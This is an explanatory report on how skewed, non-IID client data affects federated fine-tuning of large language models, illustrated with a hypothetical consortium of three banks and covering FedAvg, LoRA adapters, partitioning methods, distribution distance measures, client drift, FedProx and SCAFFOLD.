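# Non-IID client data in federated fine-tuning of large language models, and its effect on generalisation

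## Background: institutions that train one language model without pooling their data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) recounts how interest soon spread to hospitals, insurers and banks. In federated fine-tuning, institutions use the same procedure to jointly adapt an existing large language model to their own work.

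*A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares federated fine-tuning with two alternatives. Institutions could copy all their records to one place and fine-tune there, but privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation are often an obstacle. Or each institution could fine-tune alone, on a dataset that may be too small or too uniform. Federated fine-tuning keeps raw records at their source, which mitigates privacy risks, according to *TechDispatch #1/2025* (EDPS, 2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection authority. Some risk remains, since McMahan and colleagues note that for some simple text models an update reveals exactly which words a user typed.

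*Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations* (Spadea and Seneviratne, 2025) describes a consortium of banks in different jurisdictions that jointly train a language model to suggest investments. The example throughout this report is a hypothetical consortium of this kind with three members, a Greek savings bank with many small savers, a German online broker whose customers like risk, and a private bank in Luxembourg for the wealthy. In federated learning, each bank is called a *client*, and the people who hold accounts there are its customers.

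Real banks sort their customers along these lines. *FAR-Trans* (Sanz-Cruzado, Droukas and McCreadie, 2024) contains anonymised records of 29,090 customers of one large European bank, which served Greek investors. The bank classed 18,610 of them as "mass" customers, with under €60,000 in managed assets, and 8,906 as "premium", with more. It used a 25-question questionnaire to place customers in one of four risk profiles, from conservative to aggressive, and estimated the profiles of those who had not filled it in. If one institution's customers vary this much, the customers of three institutions with different countries and business models will vary more, and each institution will have a different mix.

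### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, from the paper by McMahan and colleagues. Write $w$ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Bank $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, and all $K$ banks together have $n$. Let $F_k(w)$ be the average loss, or error, of the model on bank $k$'s own examples. The banks want weights that make this sum small:

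$$F(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w)$$

Each $F_k$ is an average over $n_k$ examples, so multiplying it by $n_k/n$ gives every example the same weight, whichever bank holds it. $F$ is therefore the loss the banks would minimise if they pooled their records.

Training runs in rounds, and round $t$ goes like this:

1. The server picks the banks that will train: all of them, or a random subset.
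2. It sends them the current global model, $w_t$.
3. Each chosen bank trains that model on its own records. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the weights a short step the other way, and repeats this for one or more passes through its data.
4. Each bank sends its new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$, to the server.
5. The server averages them into the next global model:

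$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

If only some banks train in a round, the sum includes only those banks and $n$ is their total number of examples, so the weights still add up to one.

Suppose the savings bank has 60,000 examples, the broker 30,000 and the private bank 10,000. Their models get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the average. With batches of 100 and a single pass through the data, the savings bank also takes 600 local steps in the round, while the private bank takes 100. A bank with more data therefore has a larger weight in the average and can also move the model further before averaging.

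Why should an average of weights be a good model at all? One case is easy to check. Let every bank take a single step of size $\eta$, using all its data at once. The average of the results is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\bigl(w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)\bigr) = w_t - \eta \nabla F(w_t),$$

which is precisely one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. From the second local step on, the banks compute their gradients at different points and the equality fails. That leaves room for client drift, the movement of each local model towards its own bank's optimum. Banks take many local steps anyway because each exchange with the server costs time and bandwidth, and more work per round means fewer rounds.

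The common starting point also matters. McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own sample. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but it did better on the full training set than either network alone when they had started from the same ones. FedAvg meets this condition because all banks begin each round from $w_t$, and in fine-tuning the first $w_t$ is already a capable model.

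### Fine-tuning, and why the banks exchange adapters

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task, here customer histories paired with suitable recommendations. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so every bank in a federation would have to send every weight in every round. For a model with billions of weights, this puts a heavy load on the network, and the training requires a lot of memory at each bank.

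Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the hypothesis that the change a model needs in order to learn a new task is simple in a precise sense: as a matrix, it has low rank. They freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and add a product of two thin matrices, so that an input $x$ now gives the output

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. At the start $A$ is random and $B$ is zero, so their product is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues adapted only the matrices in the attention layers, while *BaLoRA* (2026) describes LoRA with adapters in every linear layer.

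The pair $A$ and $B$ is the LoRA adapter. Each bank holds the same frozen model and exchanges only the adapter with the server. In the simplest scheme, the banks run FedAvg on the adapters alone, and $w$ in the formulas above now stands for the entries of $A$ and $B$. For Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, Spadea and Seneviratne train an adapter of 33 million parameters, which takes up 15.75 megabytes at four bits per number. The whole model would take up about two gigabytes at the same precision. After training, a bank can add $BA$ to $W_0$, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. It can also keep the two separate and swap one adapter for another, so storing several versions of a model takes little extra space.

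### What makes data non-IID

IID stands for "independent and identically distributed". In a federation, it describes the datasets that would result from pooling all the banks' records and redistributing them at random. Each bank's loss $F_k$ would then equal the overall loss $F$ on average, and every bank's training would move the model in roughly the same direction. With non-IID data, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $F$.

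More formally, Avent and colleagues describe drawing first a client $i$ and then an example from that client's own distribution $P_i(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the right answer. For the banks, $x$ is a customer's history together with the state of the market, and $y$ is the investment to recommend. Data are usually called non-IID when $P_i$ differs from $P_j$ for some pair of clients. Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* that nobody can directly observe this difference between the underlying processes in a finite dataset, and that even two random samples from the same process will differ a little.

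The difference can sit in several places, and it matters which.

**Customer mix.** The savings bank sees mostly cautious people with little to invest, and the private bank sees mostly rich ones. This is population skew, in which the inputs $P_i(x)$ differ but the right advice for any given customer may be the same at every bank. Differences in language also count, since one bank's records are in Greek and another's are in German. A single model can in principle serve everybody, because there is one correct rule to learn and each bank's data covers a different part of it.

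**Labels.** The right answer is usually a bond at the savings bank and a share at the broker, so the frequencies of the answers, $P_i(y)$, differ. This is often a result of population skew. Suppose a bond is right for 90% of conservative customers and 10% of aggressive ones at every institution. If 80% of the savings bank's customers are conservative and only 20% of the broker's are, a bond will be right in 74% of cases at the savings bank and 26% at the broker, although both follow the same rule.

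**Concept shift.** Two customers of different banks have the same savings, history and appetite for risk, but only one lives in a country that exempts its government bonds from tax. The best recommendation differs, so $P_i(y \mid x)$ differs, and no single answer can be right at both banks. Avent and colleagues conclude that some form of personalisation may then be essential. If the prompt names the customer's country, however, the inputs differ and the model can learn both rules. A language model will often pick up such clues from free text without anyone having planned it, which makes concept shift harder to distinguish from population skew.

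**Dataset size.** The savings bank has six times as many examples as the private bank. Jimenez and colleagues treat this quantity skew as separate from the others because it can occur even when all the distributions are identical. In that case, the small bank's update is just noisier. If the banks' customer mixes also differ, quantity skew tilts the global model towards the largest bank's customers.

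Dataset size also concerns the people who build these systems. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 researchers, engineers and managers. When skew came up, about as many interviewees discussed the volume of data as its distribution. They often worried about fairness, for example that a bank contributing little data gets the same model as one contributing a lot. One interviewee from finance had sampled the test data as if the banks were on separate continents.

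### A few banks are not a million phones

Much of the theory of federated learning was developed for phones, a setting called *cross-device*. Collaboration between organisations is called *cross-silo*. Avent and colleagues put the typical cross-silo federation at 2 to 100 clients and the largest cross-device ones at up to ten billion. A phone probably takes part in training once, if at all, and may drop out halfway through when its battery runs low. An organisation such as a bank is identifiable, has its own data centre, is bound by a contract, and can train in every round. It also holds far more data than a phone and, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), faces looser limits on computing and communication.

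Having few clients can both reduce and increase the effects of skew. The server can include every bank in every round, so it need not rely on a random sample that may be unrepresentative. But one unusual bank among three can affect the average far more than one unusual phone among millions, because it is a third of the federation and may hold most of the data. Banks also have more data than phones to train on between averages, so their local models can move further apart.

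The institutions also have their own interests, and they may be competitors. In the projects that Kuo and colleagues heard about, legal contracts governed the collaboration and a single trusted party coordinated it. Before signing, a bank's board will ask whether the shared model beats one trained on the bank's data alone, which a phone's owner rarely asks about a shared keyboard model. A shared model can perform well on average across the federation and still be worse for a particular bank than the bank's own model.

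### Four things "the model generalises" can mean

In ordinary machine learning, a model generalises if it does well on new data from the same source as its training data. A federation has several sources, so "generalises" can mean at least four things.

Generalisation can mean how well the model works on *a client's own future customers*. The savings bank helped to train the model and wants to use it on people who open accounts next year. The usual test uses some of the bank's existing records, held back from training. This is slightly easier than the real task, because next year's customers and prices will differ somewhat from this year's.

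Generalisation can also mean how well the model works for *the other participating clients*. The model may suit the savings bank, which supplied 60% of the examples, but give poor advice to the private bank's customers. An average over all customers would barely show this, so this kind of test needs a separate score for each bank.

The third meaning of generalisation concerns institutions that took no part in training, such as a fourth bank that buys the finished model. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, treat clients as draws from a larger population of possible clients. They separately measure the out-of-sample gap, which is the drop in performance from participants' training data to their unseen data, and the participation gap, which is the drop from that unseen data to newcomers' data. *Generalization in Federated Learning*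 (2025) keeps the same two levels. Both papers average over all the participants, which merges the first two meanings into one number. The idea of a population also suits a million phones better than three banks that happened to sign a contract, since those three are hardly a fair sample of banks.

Finally, the claim can be about *another market*, as when the consortium takes its model to Brazil, where the assets, taxes, language and investors' habits are all different. Yuan and colleagues distinguish this case from the previous one by what happens as more clients join. If newcomers come from the same population as the participants, each additional bank brings the training data closer to what the newcomers will need. If they come from outside that population, the training data never converges on what they need, and adding a hundred more European banks might barely improve the model for Brazil.

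## How experiments create and measure skewed clients

To test any of these four kinds of generalisation, researchers need several clients whose data differ, but real institutions rarely publish their data. Most researchers therefore divide one public dataset among artificial clients. How they divide it determines which kinds of skew the experiment contains. Dividing a single dataset also allows an IID control, in which researchers redistribute the same examples at random, repeat the training, and attribute the change in the results to the skew.

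### Dealing out examples by label

The Dirichlet partition is the most common method. Of the 235 papers in the survey by Jimenez and colleagues, 27% use it. The Dirichlet distribution produces random lists of proportions that add up to one. In the version that Yuan and colleagues describe, each client draws one such list, with an entry for every label, and then receives examples in those proportions. A list $q_1, \dots, q_C$ over $C$ labels has a probability density proportional to

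$$\prod_{c=1}^{C} q_c^{\alpha - 1},$$

so a single number, $\alpha$, controls the skew. Suppose the only labels are "bond" and "share". With $\alpha = 100$, bonds make up close to half of the examples at nearly every bank. With $\alpha = 1$, any percentage from 0 to 100 is equally likely. With $\alpha = 0.1$, about three banks in four have at least 95% of their examples under one label.

This produces label skew, and a separate Dirichlet draw over dataset sizes can add quantity skew. But within each label, the examples are a random sample, so bond buyers at one artificial bank have the same range of ages, languages and wealth as those at every other. At real banks, these characteristics would differ too.

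Partitioning data by label also introduces an unintended concept shift unless the input fully determines the answer. In the earlier example, a bond is right in 90% of cases for conservative customers and 10% for aggressive ones. If equal numbers of both are pooled and then divided by label, so that bonds again make up 74% of the examples at one bank and 26% at another, nine in ten of the bond examples at each bank still come from conservative customers. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a bond is right for a conservative customer is then 96% at the first bank and 76% at the second, whereas it was 90% at both under population skew.

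### Dealing out customers by profile

Researchers can instead group customers by recorded attributes, such as wealth class and risk appetite. They draw a random target mix of these attributes for each simulated bank and fill the bank with matching customers. This produces population skew, along with the label skew that it would cause at a real bank. Spadea and Seneviratne use randomised profiles of this kind for their simulated institutions.

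The method can only vary recorded attributes. If all the customers come from one bank's files, they share that bank's products, tax rules and language, so there is no concept shift like that between a Greek bank and a German one. Drawing each attribute independently can also produce combinations that are rare in reality.

It also matters whether the model's input includes the attribute. Spadea and Seneviratne describe a customer to the model through past trades. Two customers with the same short trading history may have very different fortunes, and the better recommendation may depend on which bank they use. Because the input contains only the trades, this is concept shift for the model, even though the researchers changed only the customer mix.

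For numerical data, *FedArtML* (Jimenez Gutierrez, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a software tool for creating federated datasets, uses a cruder version. It averages each example's features, sorts the averages into bins and divides the bins among clients with a Dirichlet draw. An average of age, income and number of trades describes a customer poorly, so a large skew in this average need not mean that the banks serve different people.

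### One domain or task per client

Experiments with language models can easily give every client a different kind of text. *FederatedScope-LLM* (2023), a package for federated fine-tuning, includes coding exercises split among nine clients, each of which holds answers in only one programming language. In another of its datasets, eight clients each hold one type of task, such as question answering or information extraction.

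When clients are split by task or language, their inputs and answers differ sharply, with little or no overlap. There is usually no concept shift, because the prompt makes clear which task or language the user wants, and one model can learn all of them. Concept shift would arise if a coding exercise did not name the language, because the right answer would be Java at one client and Python at another.

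This setup is a useful test of whether averaging can combine separate skills, but it does not closely represent clients such as three banks that all do the same job for different people. The package also includes grade-school mathematics questions distributed at random, but these are not an IID control for the coding exercises, because comparing the two would mix the effect of skew with the difference between mathematics and programming. For a proper control, the researchers would have to distribute the coding exercises themselves at random.

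### Natural partitions

Some datasets record who produced each example, so researchers can treat each source as a client. Yuan and colleagues use handwritten characters grouped by writer, lines from Shakespeare grouped by the character who speaks them, and posts on the programming site Stack Overflow grouped by user. For language models, *FedLLM-Bench* (2024) offers four datasets whose clients differ in language, quality, quantity, instruction type, text length and preferences. Differences in preferences can amount to concept shift, because two people may prefer different answers to the same question.

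A natural partition can contain every kind of skew at once, whereas the survey by Jimenez and colleagues found no artificial method that controlled even two kinds together. But researchers using a natural partition cannot increase one kind of skew while holding the rest fixed, so they cannot easily tell which kind caused a drop in performance. They can still run an IID control by shuffling the data across clients. Many available datasets also treat individual authors as clients, which is closer to a federation of phones than to one of banks, where each client's data already averages over the habits of thousands of people.

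### Measuring the distance between two banks

A value of $\alpha$ describes how somebody made the clients, but not how different they turned out. For that, researchers compare the resulting distributions directly. A common choice is the Hellinger distance. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the proportions of category $c$ at two clients, it is

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_c \left(\sqrt{p_c} - \sqrt{q_c}\right)^2}.$$

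It is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the clients have no category in common. Suppose that banks A and B both sort their customers into mass, premium and professional:

| Customer group | Bank A | Bank B | Squared difference of the roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Premium | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.202 |
| Professional | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.009 |

The last column adds up to about 0.41. Half of that is 0.205, and its square root is 0.45.

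*Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Sherpa.ai, uses 0.5 as the point at which non-IID effects become noticeable. At 0.45, banks A and B would fall just short of it, although most of A's customers are small savers and most of B's are not.

Experiments provide some support for this threshold. In *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with 30 clients at several levels of label skew. On CIFAR-10, which contains ten classes of photographs, FedAvg's accuracy was 66.1% at a distance of 0, 63.4% at 0.5, 58.9% at 0.75 and 43.2% at 0.9. On Covtype, a tabular dataset with seven unevenly represented classes, accuracy had already fallen from 95.0% to 84.9% at 0.5. The loss grows gradually, and the point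 at which it becomes noticeable depends on the dataset.

These distances are also between labels, whereas the 0.45 is between customer groups. When the same researchers split CIFAR-10 among clients by its features, using the binning method from *FedArtML*, accuracy barely changed even at a distance of 0.9. The choice of variable also changes the distance itself. In the earlier example, 80% of the savings bank's customers and 20% of the broker's were conservative, which gives a Hellinger distance of 0.45. The resulting labels, 74% bonds against 26%, are only 0.35 apart. A Hellinger distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report which variable they measured.

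The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each client with the average of the two, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_c p_c \log_2 \frac{p_c}{m_c}.$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and can become infinite if one of them lacks a category. Comparing each client with the average, $M$, avoids this because $M$ contains every category that either client has. For banks A and B, $M$ is (0.50, 0.425, 0.075) and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.28. Jimenez Gutierrez and colleagues use its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.53. A threshold for one measure therefore does not carry over to the other, since these two banks are below 0.5 on the first and above it on the second.

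With more than two clients, Jimenez Gutierrez and colleagues average the distance over all pairs, which can hide an outlier. If nine banks have identical customers and a tenth shares none of them, only 9 of the 45 pairs differ, and the average is 0.2. By the usual threshold, this federation would count as nearly IID, yet the tenth bank may get a model that is useless to it. For a small consortium, the list of pairwise distances is short enough to print in full.

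Banks already have a measure of their own. Credit departments use the Population Stability Index to check whether this year's applicants still resemble those on whom a scoring model was built. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Elbamby and colleagues (2025), in *Clust-PSI-PFL*, apply it to federated learning by comparing each client's proportions $p_c$ with the federation's overall proportions $g_c$:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_c (g_c - p_c) \ln \frac{g_c}{p_c}$$

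If A and B are equally large, A scores 0.44, of which 0.29 comes from its shortage of premium customers. The index therefore shows which group is responsible for the mismatch. However, each bank must send its counts to the server, and it may not want competitors to learn how many premium customers it has. The researchers suggest adding noise to the counts or combining them under encryption.

### Why these measures miss concept shift

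All of these measures compare how often something occurs, usually labels or types of customer, so they can miss concept shift, which is a difference in how the labels relate to the customer types. For example, two banks might each have half conservative and half aggressive customers. At the first, the right answer is always a bond for the conservative customers and a share for the aggressive ones. At the second, it is the reverse. Both banks have 50% conservative customers and 50% bonds, so the Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon measures are zero for customer types and for labels, even though every customer should get different advice at each bank.

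Applying the formulas to pairs of customer type and answer could detect this. "Conservative, bond" would then occur half the time at the first bank and never at the second, and the distance would be 1. But that distance also rises when only the customer mix differs. To isolate concept shift, the banks would have to compare answers separately within each type of customer. This is easy with two types, but almost every free-text input is unique, so the banks can't count how often each answer occurs for a given input.

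Measures based on labels alone have a related weakness. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that these measures miss shifts within a class. If two banks both recommend bonds half the time, one to Greek pensioners and the other to German students, the measured distance between them is still zero.

The survey by Jimenez and colleagues describes a more direct check called model travelling, in which researchers move a model trained at one client to another and record how much accuracy it loses. Both concept shift and an unfamiliar mix of customers would cause a loss, but the banks could separate the two causes by looking at customers of the same type.

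### Label skew without a gap for newcomers

The choice of partition also affects what an experiment can show about institutions outside the federation. Yuan and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a set of handwritten digits among clients. The natural partition made each writer a client, while a Dirichlet partition over the labels created artificial clients, one of which might have many sevens and few twos. They measured the participation gap, which is the drop in performance on clients that did not take part in training.

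The natural partition by writer had a clear participation gap, while the Dirichlet clients had almost none, despite having more label skew. A researcher who used only the Dirichlet clients would have wrongly concluded that the model works as well on newcomers' handwriting as on participants'.

Yuan and colleagues explain this by looking at what the training clients contain together. Let $f(w; \xi)$ be the model's loss on an example $\xi$, let $p_c(\xi)$ be the density of client $c$'s data, and let $\bar p(\xi)$ be the average density over all possible clients. With $m$ participating clients of equal weight, the participation gap is

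$$\int f(w; \xi) \left( \bar p(\xi) - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{c=1}^{m} p_c(\xi) \right) d\xi.$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the whole population's data and the participants' data. If a few clients are enough to make it nearly zero, new clients' data contains almost nothing unfamiliar, and the gap nearly disappears for any model.

The more varied each client's data are, the fewer clients it takes to cover the population. A Dirichlet client's handwritten sevens come from many writers, so a handful of such clients cover most ways of writing a seven. When each client is a real writer with one style, it takes many clients to cover them all. Similarly, an artificial bank made by label skew draws its bond buyers from the entire pool, so a new bank made this way differs only in its ratio of bonds to shares. A real new bank may serve people unlike any in the training data.

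To check this, the researchers estimated the entropy of the clients' data, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. They trained small generative models on the images that individual clients held for a single digit. The average was 48 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) for the Dirichlet clients and 44 for the natural ones. Their appendix gives 50 and 40, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the Dirichlet clients have higher entropy in both sets of figures. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because natural and Dirichlet clients also differ in other ways.

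### Building more realistic clients from a pooled dataset

Most datasets do not record who produced each example. For these, Yuan and colleagues propose a semantic partition, which gives each artificial client examples that resemble one another. Simply clustering the whole dataset would not work well, because the clusters would largely follow the labels, with all the cats in one and all the ships in another. They avoid this by working in two stages:

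1. Within each label, a pretrained network turns every image into a list of numbers that captures its content. A statistical model, a Gaussian mixture, then sorts the images of that label into as many clusters as there will be clients.
2. The clusters of one label are matched with the most similar clusters of another, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the cost of a match. The procedure goes through the labels in random order until each client has one cluster from every label.

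For the digits, the first stage would group sevens written in a similar style, and the second would join slanted sevens to slanted twos. Digit clients built this way had an average entropy much closer to that of real writers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a Dirichlet partition over labels again produced almost no participation gap, but the semantic partition did produce one.

A consortium could adapt this method to customer records. It could use a language model to represent each customer's history, group similar customers separately among those who should get a bond and those who should get a share, and then match the bond groups with the share groups. The resulting artificial banks would have distinct clienteles even if nobody had recorded wealth or risk appetite. However, which customers count as similar would depend on the model used, and Yuan and colleagues tested the method only on images.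 The method also cannot supply tax rules or investment habits that are missing from the original pool.

### Skew by the letter of the correct answer

Experiments with language models often use multiple-choice questions, where the most convenient label is the letter of the correct option. The Sherpa.ai benchmark uses this label to divide each of two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, among five artificial institutions. It uses a Dirichlet partition with $\alpha = 1$, so one institution may have mostly questions whose answer is A and another mostly questions whose answer is C.

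A Hellinger distance of 0.5 between the five institutions' distributions of correct answer letters can occur without any skew in their patient populations. Shuffling the order of the options in every question would spread the correct letters evenly and remove the measured skew, while leaving the diseases, patients and correct treatments unchanged. Even before the shuffle, each institution has roughly the same mix of heart disease and childhood illness, apart from chance.

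The skew does have some effect. A model trained at an institution where C is usually correct can reduce its training loss by favouring C whatever the question, which will lower its score on an exam with balanced answers. Averaging the five models may partly cancel these biases, because the biases are towards different letters. The experiment therefore tests whether federated training can cope with a bias in the answer format. The benchmark's finding that federated training came close to training on pooled data is weak evidence of how it would perform across hospitals that treat different people.

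The same benchmark's two financial datasets are somewhat better in this respect. Their letters stand for negative, neutral and positive sentiment, so an uneven split at least changes the content. The split still does not represent different customers, because the texts are news items and short online posts. It would be better, and easy, to split the medical questions by subject. MedMCQA covers 21 medical subjects, so this would give each artificial hospital its own specialities.

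## How training on skewed data pulls the shared model apart

Whichever way an experimenter divides the data, skew affects the shared model through client drift, in which local training pulls each bank's copy of the model towards that bank's own customers. A small consortium can't avoid drift by including every bank in every round. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) proves that drift can slow federated averaging even when all clients take part and each computes its gradients on all its data.

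### How much the banks' gradients disagree

Gradient dissimilarity is the mean squared distance between each bank's gradient and the gradient of the joint loss:

$$\zeta^2(w) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F(w) \rVert^2$$

This version gives all $K$ banks equal weight. The value of $\zeta^2$ is close to zero when the banks have plentiful IID data, and large when a change to the model that would benefit one bank's customers would harm another's.

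Unlike the distances between label or customer frequencies, $\zeta^2$ can reveal concept shift, because two banks whose identical customers need opposite advice have different gradients. The banks can also measure $\zeta^2$ without sharing records if each sends the server its gradient at the current global model.

Karimireddy and colleagues express the same idea as a bound, assuming that the average of $\lVert \nabla F_k \rVert^2$ is at most $G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla F \rVert^2$. Since that average equals $\lVert \nabla F \rVert^2 + \zeta^2$, $\zeta^2$ is at most $G^2$ when $B = 1$. They construct bowl-shaped losses on which the error of FedAvg after $R$ rounds is at least proportional to $G^2/R^2$. On these losses, doubling $G$ doubles the number of rounds the banks need for a given accuracy.

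### Two banks and one weight

Suppose the model has a single weight, $w$, and a higher $w$ makes it recommend more shares. The savings bank's loss is $0.5(w-0)^2$, which is lowest at 0. The broker's loss is $1.5(w-4)^2$, which is lowest at 4. The joint loss is the average of the two. Its gradient is $2w - 6$, so it is lowest at $w = 3$. This is closer to the broker's optimum because the broker's loss rises three times as steeply away from its minimum.

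At $w = 3$, the savings bank's gradient is 3 and the broker's is $-3$, so they cancel in the average, although $\zeta^2$ is 9. If both banks train from there with a step size of 0.1, the savings bank is at 2.7 and the broker at 3.3 after one step, and the average is still 3. After a second step they are at 2.43 and 3.51, and the average falls to 2.97. Each step takes the broker 30% of the remaining way to its own optimum, but the savings bank only 10%, so the broker's gradient shrinks faster and the savings bank keeps moving after the broker has almost stopped.

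Over many rounds with $H$ local steps each, FedAvg settles at

$$w = 4 \cdot \frac{1 - 0.7^H}{(1 - 0.7^H) + (1 - 0.9^H)}.$$

The table shows the result for several values of $H$, and for a smaller step size.

| Local steps per round | Step size | FedAvg settles at | Joint loss above the minimum | Rounds to get 90% of the way there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.00 | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.68 | 0.10 | 3 |
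| 20 | 0.1 | 2.13 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Until each bank converges | 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.001 | 24 |

If each bank trains until it converges, the savings bank always returns 0 and the broker always returns 4. The server averages these to 2, however steep either loss is.

This error comes from combining skew with multiple local steps per round. With one local step per round, FedAvg finds the joint optimum despite the skew. If both banks had their optimum at 3, FedAvg would find it even with a thousand local steps per round. Population skew can resemble this case of a shared optimum if the model is flexible enough, but concept shift that the input does not reveal cannot. The error also depends on how steep each bank's loss is. If both losses were equally steep, the joint optimum would be 2, and the two banks' drifts would cancel exactly.

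In one experiment with a language model, averaging more often, which shortens the local training between averages, improved accuracy. In *Resource-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data*, Liu, Liao and colleagues (2025) divided film reviews among 100 devices with severe label skew, using a Dirichlet partition with $\alpha = 0.1$. They then sorted the devices into ten groups, each with nearly IID combined data. Averaging within each group 2, 5 or 10 times per round, rather than once, raised the final accuracy by about 0.2%, 1.9% and 2.1%, and communication by 7%, 43% and 114%. Averaging 5 times gave most of the accuracy gain with less than half the extra communication of averaging 10 times. Three banks with different customers cannot form such groups, but they could average all their models more often.

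Unequal datasets add a further distortion. If every bank makes one pass through its data, a bank with more data takes more local steps and also gets more weight in the average. As long as the steps are small, its influence is therefore proportional to the square of its dataset's size. For the three banks with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the shares of influence become 78%, 20% and 2%, so the private bank's share falls from 10% to 2%. FedNova, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test in *Dysco*, addresses this by normalising each client's update for the amount of local training.

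### A slower model or a worse one

Drift can leave a lasting error in the model or slow its training, and the table shows that the banks can reduce the error by taking smaller steps, though training then takes longer. With five steps of size 0.1, FedAvg quickly settles at the wrong point, and further rounds don't improve it. With five steps of size 0.01, it ends up almost exactly at the joint optimum but takes eight times as many rounds. The result of Karimireddy and colleagues concerns this slowdown.

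Many experiments stop after a fixed number of rounds, and a low score could then have either cause. If accuracy is still rising, the banks may only need more rounds. If it has levelled off below the score of the IID control, more rounds with the same settings won't help, and the banks should try shorter local training or smaller steps. They can't tell which is happening from their local losses. In *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed clients' training losses falling while the global model's performance on validation data stalled or got worse.

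Sharing one model also causes some loss that a better optimiser cannot remove. At the joint optimum of 3, the savings bank's own loss is 4.5, whereas a model trained only for its customers would reduce it to zero. Correcting for drift brings the shared model closer to the joint optimum, but that optimum may still suit one of the banks badly.

### FedProx and SCAFFOLD

FedProx limits how far each bank can move. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, add a penalty to each bank's loss, so that in round $t$ it minimises

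$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2} \lVert w - w_t \rVert^2.$$

The gradient of the penalty is $\mu(w - w_t)$, which pulls a bank's model back towards the global model more strongly the further it moves away. In the two-bank example, if each bank trains to convergence on this new objective, the global model settles at $12(1+\mu)/(6+4\mu)$. That is 2 without the penalty, 2.4 with $\mu = 1$ and 2.87 with $\mu = 10$. The result approaches 3 as $\mu$ grows but never reaches it. Convergence is also slow, and with $\mu = 10$ the banks need 14 rounds to get 90% of the way to 2.87. FedProx therefore trades speed for accuracy, much as smaller steps do. Karimireddy and colleagues compare convergence rates and also conclude that FedProx has no theoretical advantage over FedAvg.

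SCAFFOLD, the method that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, corrects the direction of each step. Bank $k$ keeps an estimate $c_k$ of its own gradient, called a control variate, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, $c$. At every local step, the bank moves by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \bigl( \nabla F_k(w) - c_k + c \bigr).$$

The correction removes what is specific to each bank's gradient and keeps what the banks have in common. At $w = 3$ in the example, the right estimates are $c_1 = 3$ and $c_2 = -3$, so $c = 0$. The savings bank's corrected gradient is then $3 - 3 + 0 = 0$, and the broker's is also zero, so neither bank moves, however many local steps it takes. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) defines ideal control variates as those that make every client's corrected gradient zero at the shared optimum.

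In theory this removes the lasting error, whereas FedProx only reduces it. It requires each bank to store its estimate between rounds and exchange it with the server along with its weights, which roughly doubles the traffic. Banks can easily do this, but a phone that trains only once has no earlier estimate to use.

### What the corrections gain with language models

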